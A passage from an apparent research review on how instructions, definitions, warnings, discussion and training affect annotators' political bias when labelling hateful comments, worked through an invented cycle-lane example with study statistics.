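Leonardelli and colleagues based the request on a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, citing it as evidence that making annotators' possible biases explicit helps to reduce them. In that study, annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive if the researchers had told them about the dialect. Röttger and colleagues summarise the result as showing that targeted prompts can reduce racial bias but do not reliably eliminate it.

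The evidence about dialect only weakly supports asking annotators to ignore their opinions. Knowing the dialect helps annotators understand a tweet, because a word that sounds rude to an outsider may be friendly or neutral to people who speak the dialect. An instruction to ignore their opinions gives them no information about the comment, and they can follow it only if they notice that their opinions are affecting them.

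The dialect information also only had to make annotators more lenient, whereas own-stance bias makes them too harsh on some comments and too lenient on others. An instruction that made a lane supporter more lenient about everything might correct their label for the shopkeeper's polite objection, but it would also make them more likely to excuse abuse of drivers.

### Does a definition help?

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of showing people a definition. They asked 56 people whether each of 20 German tweets about refugees was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. They randomly assigned each person to one of two surveys. One displayed Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other had no definition.

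| | With the definition (25 people) | Without it (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets they would ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in banning was statistically significant. People who saw the definition answered the hate speech and banning questions differently in only 18 of 500 pairs of answers. Ross and colleagues conclude that these people partly aligned their own opinions with the definition.

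A simpler explanation is that Twitter's definition was a rule about what users may not do, so anyone who decided that a tweet broke it had more or less decided that Twitter should remove it. They could have done so without changing their minds. The offensiveness ratings, which are closest to a personal reaction, hardly differed between the groups.

The definition didn't consistently improve agreement either. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across questions and groups, far below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends. Even the researchers, who knew the published definitions well, had reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets in pairs.

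The two groups also largely agreed about which tweets were worst. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the groups. People given the definition may therefore have judged the tweets in much the same way as people without it.

A short definition leaves a lot to the annotator's judgement. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but not clearly hate speech. Twitter's rule prohibited direct attacks on people because of their national origin, among other characteristics. Someone who worries about the cost of refugees and someone who volunteers at a shelter could both read that rule carefully and still disagree about whether the sentence is an attack.

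Ross and colleagues asked participants for their position on refugees but did not report whether it predicted their labels. That comparison would have been better evidence of own-stance bias than alpha is, although a sample of 56 people would have allowed only a rough estimate.

### Detailed guidelines and the limits of agreement

Röttger and colleagues got much higher agreement by using detailed guidelines. They had 60 crowd-workers in the United Kingdom label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. All 200 had divided the annotators of an earlier dataset two to one, so they were harder than average. The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups of 20:

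| Question | Further instructions | Average agreement between two workers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this is hateful? | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition: abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines, and a request to disregard whether you personally find it hateful | 93.7% | 0.78 |

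Workers given the short definition agreed with each other no more than workers asked for their personal view, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed on. This fits the results of Ross and colleagues. Workers given a one-sentence definition seem to fall back on their own judgement.

Röttger and colleagues plausibly attribute the third group's high agreement to the guidelines. But they asked only that group to disregard its feelings about the tweets, so some of the improvement could have come from the request. A fourth group with the request and the short definition would have separated the two effects.

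Does a kappa of 0.78 mean that the workers' opinions had little influence? That depends on who the workers were. Suppose that ten of the 20 held one view and ten the opposite view, and that on some tweets each side voted as a block against the other. On such a tweet, 100 of the 190 possible pairs of workers would disagree. Since pairs disagreed on only 6.3% of labels overall, at most 12% of the tweets could have divided the group like this. The limit is looser if one side is smaller:

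| Workers on each side | Most tweets that could have split the group completely by opinion |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 12% |
| 15 and 5 | 16% |
| 18 and 2 | 33% |
| 20 and 0 | No limit on shared bias |

If the workers who gave their personal view were evenly divided, the limit would be about 50%. The third group's instructions therefore left much less room for bias, as long as the group included people from both sides. If all 20 held the same view, they could have mislabelled any number of tweets in the same way. Röttger and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women in each group but recorded nothing else about the workers, so nobody can tell which row applies.

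Guidelines can also produce high agreement by favouring one side, as a rule against "deportation rhetoric" might. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least make the opinion behind them visible, so other people can challenge it.

### Which rules leave less room for opinion?

Guidelines are most useful where annotators would otherwise have to guess. Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues (2023), in *Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection*, developed rules for such cases by having annotators try a draft, discussing their disagreements and revising it. Their six annotators judged whether sentences in English and Italian news articles were subjective or objective, not whether they were hateful.

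The annotators' average kappa was 0.39 in the first round. Ruggeri and colleagues then added several rules. Under one of them, a quoted opinion doesn't make a sentence subjective, because the task concerns the opinions of the article's author. They reported an average kappa of 0.53 for the second round.

The improvement is uncertain. In the second round, half of the annotators read the sentences in random order, as in the first round, and their average kappa was also 0.53. The other half had the same new rules but read the sentences in their original order, and they averaged only 0.38. The improvement therefore appears to depend on three people, who were also labelling different sentences from those in the first round.

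After the second round, Ruggeri and colleagues decided to count speculation as subjective, for example when a journalist writes that Putin "will hope to sow uncertainty". An annotator who distrusts Putin might take this as a plain fact, but under the rule they must still label it subjective, so their opinion of Putin should matter less.

Another rule tells annotators to label a sentence subjective if its author draws a conclusion from insufficient facts. People who already believe the conclusion are more likely to think the facts are sufficient, so annotators still rely on their own opinions when they apply this rule.

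The same problem can arise with hateful comments. If the newspaper tells annotators to mark "unfair criticism" of cyclists, they have to decide what criticism would be fair, which depends on what they think of cyclists. A rule against comparing a group to vermin is easier for people on both sides to apply. The rule about quotations would also work well for hateful comments, since someone who repeats an insult to condemn it isn't expressing contempt for the target.

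### Separating disagreement from disapproval

An annotator who strongly objects to a comment may have only two labels to choose from, "hostile" and "not hostile", so choosing "hostile" is the only way to register the objection. The newspaper could instead ask separately how the commenter treats people, which side the commenter takes and whether the annotator agrees. Lo and colleagues separated a comment's stance from its acceptability, but they did not ask which side the annotator was on.

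Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023), in *Interpretation modeling*, asked for a different combination. They took 2,018 sentences from a Reddit forum where people explain their views on controversial topics and invite others to change their minds. For each sentence, at least five crowd-workers did the following:

1. They rated their attitude towards the author, from very negative to very positive.
2. They rewrote the sentence to show how they understood it.
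3. For each person or group in the sentence, they decided whether the author implied a character trait and whether this trait was good or bad.

The first step is close to asking whether the worker agrees with the author, although people can dislike an author for other reasons. The third step is close to asking about the commenter's attitude.

Workers often read the same sentence very differently. Only 14% of the sentences were unanimously labelled as judging somebody's character. When workers identified a trait, their agreement on whether the author meant it as good or bad had an alpha of 0.354. For example, one sentence criticises the ANC, South Africa's governing party at the time, for using its majority to pass Marxist policies. One worker understood this as "Author is supporting apartheid", while another thought it was about the country giving importance to "socio-economic policies".

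Allein and colleagues observe that workers' interpretations seem to depend on their attitude towards the author. If so, asking about the two separately didn't stop attitude from affecting interpretation. But the influence could also go the other way, because anyone who thinks an author supports apartheid will probably dislike that author. The study had no group that answered a single combined question, so it can't show whether separating the questions reduced bias.

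The order of the questions may also have mattered. A worker who has just rated an author "very negative" might look for something in the sentence to justify that rating. It seems safer to ask about the commenter's attitude first and the annotator's opinion last, as Hube and colleagues did. Annotators could still see at the start that they will be able to disagree later, so they wouldn't need to use the hostility label to express disagreement.

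### Breaking the judgement into steps

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, divided the judgement of hostility itself into smaller questions. Their test set contains just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators per language read each comment in its conversation and first answered two questions:

- Might someone perceive the comment as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards a person or group?
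- Is it a reasoned reply that offers a different view from the previous comment?

If both answers were no, annotators moved on to the next comment. Otherwise, they decided whether the comment was merely inappropriate, such as name-calling with no further implication. If it was more than that, they had to say whether they could identify a toxic implication and, if so, write it down. They then answered questions about who the implication targeted and what it claimed about them.

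The annotation tool turned these answers into a sentence such as "An individual will have harm come to them". Finally, annotators judged whether the commenter seemed to believe or want this.

This procedure could catch some false alarms. An annotator who supports the lane might call the shopkeeper's objection "polarising", but would then have to write down its toxic implication. If they found none, they could withdraw the label. If they wrote "cyclists don't matter", someone else could check whether the comment implies that.

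It does less to stop annotators from missing abuse. If a supporter sees nothing wrong with calling drivers parasites and answers no to both opening questions, they never reach the later ones that might have changed their mind. The newspaper could reduce this risk by having everyone answer the detailed questions, but that would mean more work on harmless comments.

Another advantage is that annotators can describe a comment without deciding whether it counts as hateful. Schouten and colleagues use fixed rules to convert these descriptions into categories from other datasets. For example, a comment falls under "threatening and intimidation" if its author intends a group or person to suffer something bad in the future. Annotators who disagree about what a platform should prohibit may still agree on that description.

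The annotators didn't agree especially well, however. The average kappa across the six languages was 0.42 for possible toxicity and 0.19 for whether a comment was a reasoned reply. Even when all three annotators saw a toxic implication, their average kappa for the kind of claim implied was 0.24.

Some of this disagreement was harmless, because a comment can have several implications and annotators had to pick the main one. Schouten and colleagues reviewed 47 English comments on which the annotators had agreed about the opening questions. For every detail examined, the annotators agreed on at least 72% of these comments after correcting mistakes and accepting one another's compatible answers. But they could see the others' answers at this stage, which probably made them more willing to accept them. Neither figure shows whether the steps reduced bias from the annotators' own views.

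### Can people predict what the other side finds offensive?

Researchers can ask annotators to imagine someone else's viewpoint rather than to have none. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how offensive they found comments on YouTube news videos and how offensive people with other political affiliations would find them. The researchers call the second judgement "vicarious offense".

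In a pilot study, 66% of the 117 crowd-workers were Democrats, so a majority label would mostly have reflected Democrats' views. The main study therefore had at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents label each of 2,310 comments.

To find out whether the predictions were any good, we can compare them with a much simpler method, which is to assume that the other group would give the same labels as one's own. The table shows the kappa between each group's actual labels and these two kinds of guess:

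| Who is guessing about whom | General comments: own labels / prediction | Comments about abortion: own labels / prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats about Republicans | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.05 / −0.01 |
| Republicans about Democrats | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.05 / −0.05 |
| Independents about Republicans | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.15 |
| Republicans about independents | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.18 |
| Independents about Democrats | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
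| Democrats about independents | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.03 / −0.04 |

Imagining the other group's reaction was hardly better than ignoring the difference between the groups on general comments, and sometimes much worse on comments about abortion. Independents' own labels matched Republicans' labels fairly well, but their predictions of Republicans' labels did not, perhaps because they overestimated how much Republicans differed from them.

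On the abortion comments, Independents and Republicans agreed with each other about what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57. But neither group's predictions matched what Democrats actually found offensive any better than chance, so a newspaper that checked only whether these annotators agreed would have wrongly thought they were doing well.

For comments about guns, all the kappas in these comparisons were close to zero. Weerasooriya and colleagues attribute the disagreement on both issues to political division. But a division between left and right doesn't easily explain why Democrats and independents, who agreed best on general comments, also failed to agree on those about guns. Perhaps many of the labels were unreliable, in which case there was little for anyone to predict.

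Imagining another viewpoint could help people even if they predict it badly. Hube and colleagues found less bias when workers had to think about how others might answer, possibly because this made the workers question their own first impressions. Weerasooriya and colleagues did not test whether predicting others' views changed people's own labels.

For a prescriptive task, how cyclists will feel is also slightly the wrong question. The lane opponent doesn't need to predict their reaction to judge whether the "smug vermin" comment is contemptuous, since cyclists could also be offended by the shopkeeper's polite request. A more relevant question is whether a fair-minded person on the other side would accept that the comment meets the definition.

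### Does it help to know more about the commenter?

Annotators may misjudge a comment because they know too little about who wrote it. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) relabelled tweets from three existing datasets after collecting two more posts by each tweet's author. They changed 31.7% of 491 stance labels, 23.3% of 120 sentiment labels and 48.7% of 76 hate speech labels from HateXplain.

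Seeing an author's other posts can help annotators judge stance. For example, many annotators misread an Irish hashtag calling for the repeal of the Eighth Amendment as opposition to legal abortion, when the amendment was the obstacle to it. They lacked background knowledge that the author's other posts or a quick search could have provided.

The figure for HateXplain is much less informative. Xiao and colleagues used only posts on which the original annotators had disagreed, so they were likely to change many labels. They relabelled the posts themselves, discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, and adopted the United Nations definition of hate speech, which the original annotators had not used. Any of these choices could explain much of the change.

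The study's tests with language models suggest that the extra posts helped with stance but contributed little for HateXplain. For stance, GPT-4o matched the new labels on 92.5% of tweets when it had all three posts and 69.3% when it had only the original. For HateXplain, the figures were 65.8% and 63.2%, a difference of two posts out of 76, and the other two models gained one and three posts. Human annotators might use the extra information better, but the study didn't compare their labels with and without it.

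When the extra posts do matter, it may be because they show who is speaking. One tweet uses a racial slur to say that an event is only for Black people. In another, the same author writes "we as a black community", so the slur is more likely to be a reclaimed word than an insult.

But more information about the commenter can increase own-stance bias. If the shopkeeper's earlier posts show that he supports a party the annotator dislikes, his polite request may look like part of a campaign. In Muddiman's experiments, people judged the same behaviour more harshly when it came from the other party. Annotators should probably see only what they need to understand the comment, such as the message it replies to or an explanation of a local term.

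Extra posts may also lead annotators to judge the person instead of the comment. Xiao and colleagues assume that someone's stance on an issue stays much the same across their posts, but they recognise that one hateful post doesn't make the person's other posts hateful. For example, a man who once called cyclists vermin may later post a polite request for a bicycle rack.

### When researchers want personal judgement

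Not all researchers want annotators to set their views aside. In *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) collected labels for 12,232 Icelandic blog comments on 25 tasks, including toxicity and hate speech. They told annotators that their personal judgement was crucial and that there were no strictly right or wrong answers. They identified commenters only by initials and inferred gender, and asked annotators to judge each comment by its content.

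*Hotter and Colder* includes "unreasonable" behaviour in its definition of toxicity, so an annotator who supports the lane could label the shopkeeper's request toxic without misapplying the definition.

For hate speech, however, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues based their definition on an article of the Icelandic penal code. When a comment seems hateful to annotators but doesn't fit the definition, some may follow the definition and others their own judgement, and a user of the dataset couldn't tell which they had done. Researchers who want both kinds of answer could ask annotators whether the comment fits the definition and, separately, whether they personally find it hateful.

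### A model instruction for the cycle-lane comments

The instruction below combines several of these ideas. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it reduces own-stance bias.

> Judge how the commenter treats people, whether or not you agree with them about the cycle lane.
>
> 1. Which people or groups does the comment mention or clearly refer to?
> 2. Does the commenter insult them, describe them as inferior, wish them harm or say they should have fewer rights than others? If so, copy the words that do this, or write down what they imply. Include them even if you think the description is true or deserved. Leave out insults that the commenter quotes in order to criticise them.
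> 3. If you wrote something for question 2, choose "hostile". Otherwise, choose "not hostile".
> 4. Is the commenter for the lane, against it or unclear?
>
> After the last comment, we will ask for your own view of the lane.

Applied as intended, it gives these answers:

| Comment | People mentioned | Words copied | Label | Commenter's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the parent who wants to keep the lane | The commenter's daughter | None | Not hostile | For |
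| B: the attack on drivers | Drivers | "lazy parasites" | Hostile | For |
| C: the shopkeeper's request | Customers | None | Not hostile | Against |
| D: the attack on cyclists | Cyclists | "smug vermin" | Hostile | Against |

A lane supporter who dislikes comment C now has to find words in it that insult somebody, and there are none. A supporter who lets comment B pass has to leave the answer blank despite the word "parasites", which is harder to do by accident than choosing "not hostile". An annotator can still excuse the comment deliberately.

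The instruction would work less well for a comment like "Wonderful, another cycle lane for people too precious to take the bus." One annotator might write that it insults cyclists as spoilt, while another might think it is mild teasing or a complaint about the council. The instruction doesn't specify how mild an insult can be and still count, so the newspaper would need to add a rule, and its own staff might disagree about where to set the limit.

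To test the instruction, the newspaper could recruit supporters and opponents of the lane and randomly give half of each group this version and the other half a single question, "Is this comment hostile?" It should then check whether supporters and opponents label the same comments more similarly with this version than with the single question. If people only agree more with others in their own group, the instruction has improved agreement without reducing the bias.

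## Do training, reminders and discussion reduce the bias?

Written instructions mostly leave annotators to notice for themselves when their opinions affect a label. A warning, a conversation with someone who disagrees, or practice on comments with known answers might help. Warnings have the most direct support, although the evidence comes from people judging whether wording is neutral, not whether it is hateful.

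### Warning annotators about their own bias

In Hube and colleagues' 2019 experiment, workers were less biased when they had to think about how others might answer or were warned about their own possible biases. Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, describe the experiment as showing that awareness of one's own bias effectively reduces it, but they don't say by how much. The amount matters to the newspaper because a warning that removed a tenth of the bias would leave lane supporters and opponents labelling comments almost as differently as before.

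To score bias, both teams looked at workers' mistakes. Gemalmaz and Yin's score depends on which side the mistakes favour, not just on how many there are. Applied to the four cycle-lane comments, the same idea separates two lane supporters who are equally inaccurate:

| Lane supporter's habit | Mistakes | Correct labels | Mistakes favouring the lane's side minus mistakes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
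| Marks whatever they disagree with as hostile | Excuses B (contempt for drivers), marks C (the shopkeeper) as hostile | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| Marks everything as hostile | Marks A (the parent) and C as hostile | 2 of 4 | 0 |

The second supporter labels poorly but doesn't favour their own side. If a warning made the first supporter label like the second, it would remove the own-stance bias without making the labels any more accurate.

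Annotators who have just read that their opinions may mislead them might become suspicious of every statement they agree with. That suspicion would usually have been right for the opinionated statements that Hube and colleagues used in 2018. But the same annotators might mark a polite comment from their own side on a newspaper's website as hostile in order to seem fair. A test of whether such warnings improve the labelling of hateful comments therefore needs to include civil comments from the annotator's own side.

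A warning is also of little use with annotators who knowingly put their own values above the instructions, like one crowd-worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence*.

### Talking to someone with different politics

Researchers can let annotators hear from someone who sees the matter differently, instead of warning them. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, borrowed this idea from peer instruction, a teaching method in which students discuss a question. Some studies of longer contact between political opponents found that it made people's beliefs more biased and others found that it made them less so, which gives little reason to expect a particular result.

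Duan, Ho and Yin (2020), in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, tested whether short conversations reduce bias. They gave 1,504 American crowd-workers a political quiz and classed 988 as liberal and 516 as conservative. Of these, 331 provided usable data in the main experiment, where they decided whether news statements were factual or opinion. One statement was that immigrants in the United States illegally have some rights under the Constitution. An earlier survey had found that people tend to call a statement factual when it suits their political side, whether or not it is factual.

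The researchers randomly assigned workers to work alone or with a partner. Those with a partner followed these steps for each statement:

1. They gave their own answer.
2. They saw their partner's answer and discussed the statement for up to two minutes, explaining why they thought they were right.
3. They each gave a final answer, which didn't have to match their partner's.

Everyone received a 20-cent bonus for each correct final answer. Random matching produced 68 pairs with the same politics and 47 with opposing politics.

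Workers who talked to a political opponent were not significantly more accurate than those who talked to an ally or worked alone. This was also true among liberals alone and among conservatives alone.

In a companion experiment, 392 workers classified computer-generated faces into two styles that differed in both skin and hair colour. The training examples drew some workers' attention to skin and others' to hair. Conversation seemed to help a little, but a partner with the same training helped about as much as one with different training. For differently trained pairs, the gain over working alone fell just short of the usual 0.05 significance cut-off (p = 0.057).

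### Why might a warning work when a conversation doesn't?

The two results may not conflict, because Duan and colleagues measured bias only as inaccuracy. Someone's bias can change while their accuracy stays the same, as the two lane supporters illustrate. A liberal who became equally generous to both sides' opinions could make as many mistakes as before. Counting how many mistakes favoured each side would have been a better test.

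The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. Suppose people working alone judge 70% of statements correctly and each person judges four, as in the experiment with faces. A simple comparison of the 94 workers paired with an opponent and the 101 who worked alone would detect a true gain of five percentage points only about a third of the time. Comparing each worker's answers before and after the conversation would have been more sensitive, but Duan and colleagues report only the comparison between groups.

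There may also have been little bias to remove in Duan and colleagues' study. Gemalmaz and Yin asked 110 workers to sort 12 statements about gun control into fact and opinion. The workers' politics correlated only weakly with the side their mistakes favoured (−0.086, not statistically significant). Duan and colleagues used different statements, so this is only weak evidence.

Partners exchanged an average of 2.7 messages per statement, barely enough for each to state a view and get a reply. Nobody told them that their politics might differ. They never learned which answers were correct, so a worker puzzled by a partner's answers could not find out that those answers were often right. Duan and colleagues suggest that the short conversations and lack of feedback kept workers from understanding each other.

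A discussion about whether a statement is factual can easily turn into one about whether it is true. Similarly, a lane supporter and a lane opponent who discuss the shopkeeper's comment may spend their two minutes on deliveries instead of on how to label it. A warning avoids these problems because it tells people directly what might be going wrong.

The newspaper still has reason to hire people who disagree with one another, because a balanced group can produce fairer majority labels even without discussion, although its members remain as biased as before. Duan and colleagues' results are less encouraging than the title of *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, an experiment on labelling political content.

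### Training rounds on election tweets

Longer discussions that allow time to revise the rules can greatly improve agreement. Before labelling their 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, Grimminger and Klinger trained annotators in rounds of 100 tweets. Two students of computational linguistics labelled the first three rounds and discussed their disagreements after each one. One of them then labelled a fourth round alongside a third student, who had the finished guidelines but had not taken part in the earlier rounds.

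The table gives their kappas. The last column is an estimate of how many of the 100 tweets they disagreed about when judging hatefulness, assuming each marked 12 as hateful or offensive, about the share in the final dataset.

| Round | Stance on Trump | Stance on Biden | Hateful or offensive | Estimated disagreements about hatefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.02 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 12 |
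| 3 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 6 |
| 4 (with the new annotator) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 8 |

In the first round, the two students agreed well about which side a tweet took but no better than chance about whether it was hateful. They evidently lacked a shared idea of what counts as hateful. They can't both have been marking every tweet against Trump as hateful, because then they would have agreed about hatefulness almost as well as about stance.

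After discussing the first round, the team described hateful and offensive speech in more detail, added examples and stressed that name-calling counts, including nicknames such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon". After discussing the second, they added abusive abbreviations that the students had missed.

The new annotator reached 0.62 with the written rules and without having heard the discussions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the rules. Her agreement was lower than 0.73, but by the estimate above the difference is only about two tweets and could easily be chance. She also agreed less about stance on Trump, so the reason for her lower agreement wasn't specific to hatefulness. Grimminger and Klinger had no group that practised without discussion, and each round used different tweets, so the separate effects of practice, discussion and better rules are unknown.

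The annotators' kappa rose from −0.02 to 0.73, but the study gives no information about whether their bias fell. It describes their ages, studies and languages, not their politics. If both students disliked Trump, they could have come to agree that mocking his voters was fair comment while mocking Biden's was abuse, and their kappa would still have risen. The nickname rule makes this less likely for nicknames, because it applies to both candidates and leaves little to interpret. Annotators would have to rely more on their own judgement for sarcasm or insinuation.

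Discussion might even spread a bias. Suppose a lane supporter who labels the "lazy parasites" comment correctly is paired with a more confident supporter who insists it is only a joke. If the first gives in, they will agree on the wrong label. To find out whether discussion corrects annotators or merely persuades them, researchers would need to recruit people from both sides and compare their labels for each side's comments before and after the discussion.

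### Practice with matched comments

Practice can address own-stance bias more directly if the comments differ only in which side they take and how they treat people. The newspaper could write sets of four like this invented one:

| | For the lane | Against the lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | "The lane works well. Please keep it." | "The lane works badly. Please remove it." |
| **Hostile** | "Drivers are pigs. Keep the lane." | "Cyclists are pigs. Remove the lane." |

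The comments in each set should be spread out among others so that annotators don't just make their answers match. Afterwards, the newspaper could show each annotator any set they had labelled inconsistently. For example, it might tell a lane supporter, "You marked the comment calling cyclists pigs as hostile, but not the one calling drivers pigs. Both insult a group, so both are hostile." An inconsistency in annotators' own labels is harder for them to dismiss than a general warning that everyone has biases.

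It is essential that quality checks include civil comments, but ordinary checks often leave them out. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers gave annotators tweets in batches of 2,500, each with four planted examples. Two came from existing hate speech datasets, and two belonged to other categories that the annotators had to identify. Annotators who missed them had to redo the batch. This catches inattentive annotators, but all four examples called for a positive label, so someone who marked every political opponent as hateful could pass. Having to redo a batch might also teach annotators to mark more tweets as hateful, whichever side they came from.

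Matching doesn't always work, because some insults have no equivalent for the other side, and swapping in the name of the majority can't balance a slur against a minority. The people who write the correct answers also have opinions, so supporters and opponents of the lane should both approve the set before anyone uses it.

Nobody seems to have tested exactly this kind of practice. The closest experiments are in *Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which trained people to spot biased language in the news. In the first, 470 people rated 23 sentences for bias. One group saw yellow highlights on the sentences that experts considered biased, another saw highlights from a classifier, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlights.

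The group trained with experts' highlights did better on the new sentences than the control group, with a Cohen's d of 0.25, which means that a randomly chosen person from the trained group would outscore one from the control group about 57% of the time. The classifier's highlights had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The control group also improved between the two sets, presumably because rating sentences is practice, so training would probably seem more effective than it is in a trial without a control group.

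The second experiment, with 846 Americans, compared ways of highlighting bias. People practised on articles about gun restrictions and then marked biased passages in an article about the James Webb telescope. Underlining the biased phrases helped most. Highlighting whole sentences helped only those who hadn't seen the phrases underlined. This gives some support for asking annotators to copy the insulting words from a comment instead of just labelling it.

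Spinde and colleagues also marked phrases typical of the political left or right for some participants. During practice, 71% of these participants picked the more biased of two articles, compared with 63% of the others. Afterwards, they were slightly worse at finding biased sentences, though this difference was only just significant. Still, the newspaper should probably draw annotators' attention to the insult in a practice comment rather than to which side it came from.

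These experiments test whether training improves accuracy, not whether it makes people fairer to their opponents. Spinde and colleagues chose the telescope article because it was uncontroversial, so participants had no side to favour. The first experiment is better suited to testing fairness, because its sentences came from outlets across the political spectrum and participants had reported their own politics. The researchers found no sign that the training worked better for one political side than another. They did not report whether it made people less lenient towards outlets on their own side, but someone could check this using the data they published.

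Feedback may also reduce favouritism. In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, Duan, Ho and Yin studied people who judged how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend. Feedback from a statistical model designed to treat groups fairly nudged people towards fairer judgements in cases where they had strongly favoured their own group. The study looked at favouritism towards defendants rather than opinions, but an annotator who excuses an insult from someone who shares their views may be making a similar mistake.

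Recent annotation projects usually describe their training without testing its effect. For *ALTO* (2026), a dataset of online gender-based abuse from Africa and the Levant, the lead researcher and expert annotators trained all the annotators beforehand and gave them guidelines with worked examples, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Each language's expert also settled disagreements between its two annotators, so an expert's own opinions could have affected the labels through both the training and these decisions.

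### Do experts do better than novices?

Experienced crowdworkers still showed the bias in Hube and colleagues' 2019 experiment. Requiring experience also burdens workers. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that reaching 5,000 accepted tasks, a common entry requirement, takes more than two months. It also found that less experienced workers could produce high-quality labels for two language tasks, including judging sentiment. The newspaper would therefore gain little by requiring experience.

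Knowledge of the subject is more useful, but it does not make annotators impartial. The annotators for *ALTO* were women from the regions studied, who may recognise local insults and threats that an outsider would miss. They could still disagree about feminism or religion, and be more forgiving of comments that match their own views.

*High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) suggests that expert annotators may be biased too. The researchers asked experts to judge how positive or negative a text was, not how they felt about it, but a model trained on the labels still showed political bias towards well-known politicians. The researchers think the annotators most likely labelled texts about politicians in line with their own political views. They acknowledge that the link between the annotators' politics and the model's bias is not definitive. Texts about some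 politicians might have been more negative than texts about others, in which case a model could learn the association from accurate labels.

The newspaper could instead give annotators a test and keep those who pass. Hakimi and colleagues dropped two of their eight annotators after a qualifying round on comments about immigrants. They list not screening for political leaning as a limitation and recommend that future studies do so. With six annotators left, one or two strong partisans could decide many of the majority labels. A test can also increase the bias if its answers favour one side, because it will then remove annotators from the other.

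### Cost and lasting effects

Warning annotators adds almost nothing to a project's budget, while training and discussion can take up much of it. Grimminger and Klinger's four rounds required 800 readings of tweets, compared with 3,000 for the final labels, not counting discussion time. Only one person labelled the final dataset, so it also contains any bias that person still had after training.

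Discussing every comment would cost far more. If two annotators spent the full two minutes discussing each of 10,000 comments, the discussions alone would take about 670 hours of paid time. Discussing only a sample would be cheaper. The sample would preferably include comments on which the annotators agreed, since a bias they share would not show up as disagreement.

Paying annotators for accuracy is not an obvious substitute for training. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that performance pay made no difference when people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. A bonus can only help annotators who know what they are doing wrong, and it will reward people for copying any bias in the newspaper's own answers.

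How long any improvement lasts is unknown. Spinde and colleagues tested people immediately after training and list the duration of the effect as an open question. Annotators may work for weeks, during which they may forget a warning they read at the start, or a heated local dispute could strengthen their opinions. The newspaper could plant new matched comments throughout the job and check whether annotators start treating the two sides differently again. If they do, it could repeat the practice, but it would also have to decide what to do with the labels they had given since the last check.

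## Can the bias be measured and corrected in labels already collected?

Suppose the newspaper discovers halfway through a job that its annotators have been favouring their own side. Relabelling everything would be expensive, and new annotators might do the same. The newspaper could instead estimate the bias in the existing labels and adjust for it. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this, but most of the evidence comes from simulations or from tasks other than labelling hateful comments. The corrections also remove little of the bias when all the annotators are on the same side.

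### What the newspaper needs to know

The newspaper needs each annotator's individual labels, because a majority label doesn't show who dissented. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that researchers often publish only the combined label, or leave out information about the annotators. The newspaper also needs each annotator's opinion of the cycle lane. It can still ask for this after the labelling, as Hube and colleagues did, provided it can reach the annotators and they haven't changed their minds.

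The comments themselves may not allow a fair comparison, because one side's may be nastier. The newspaper could add some matched comments to the next batch, then compare each annotator's mistakes on comments they agree with and comments they oppose. Suppose a lane supporter makes these mistakes (the figures are invented):

| | Comments for the lane | Comments against the lane | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
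| Civil comments marked as hostile | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hostile comments missed | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

Both differences favour the supporter's own side. They are worth keeping separate because false alarms could lead the newspaper to remove civil criticism, while missed abuse stays on the website. But with only 25 civil comments on each side, 4% and 12% would be one mistake and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averages for all supporters and all opponents are more reliable than one person's score.

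Calculating these percentages requires correct labels for the matched comments. Without those labels, the newspaper can still check whether supporters and opponents label the same comments differently, but it can't tell which group is wrong.

### Why kappa doesn't reveal the bias

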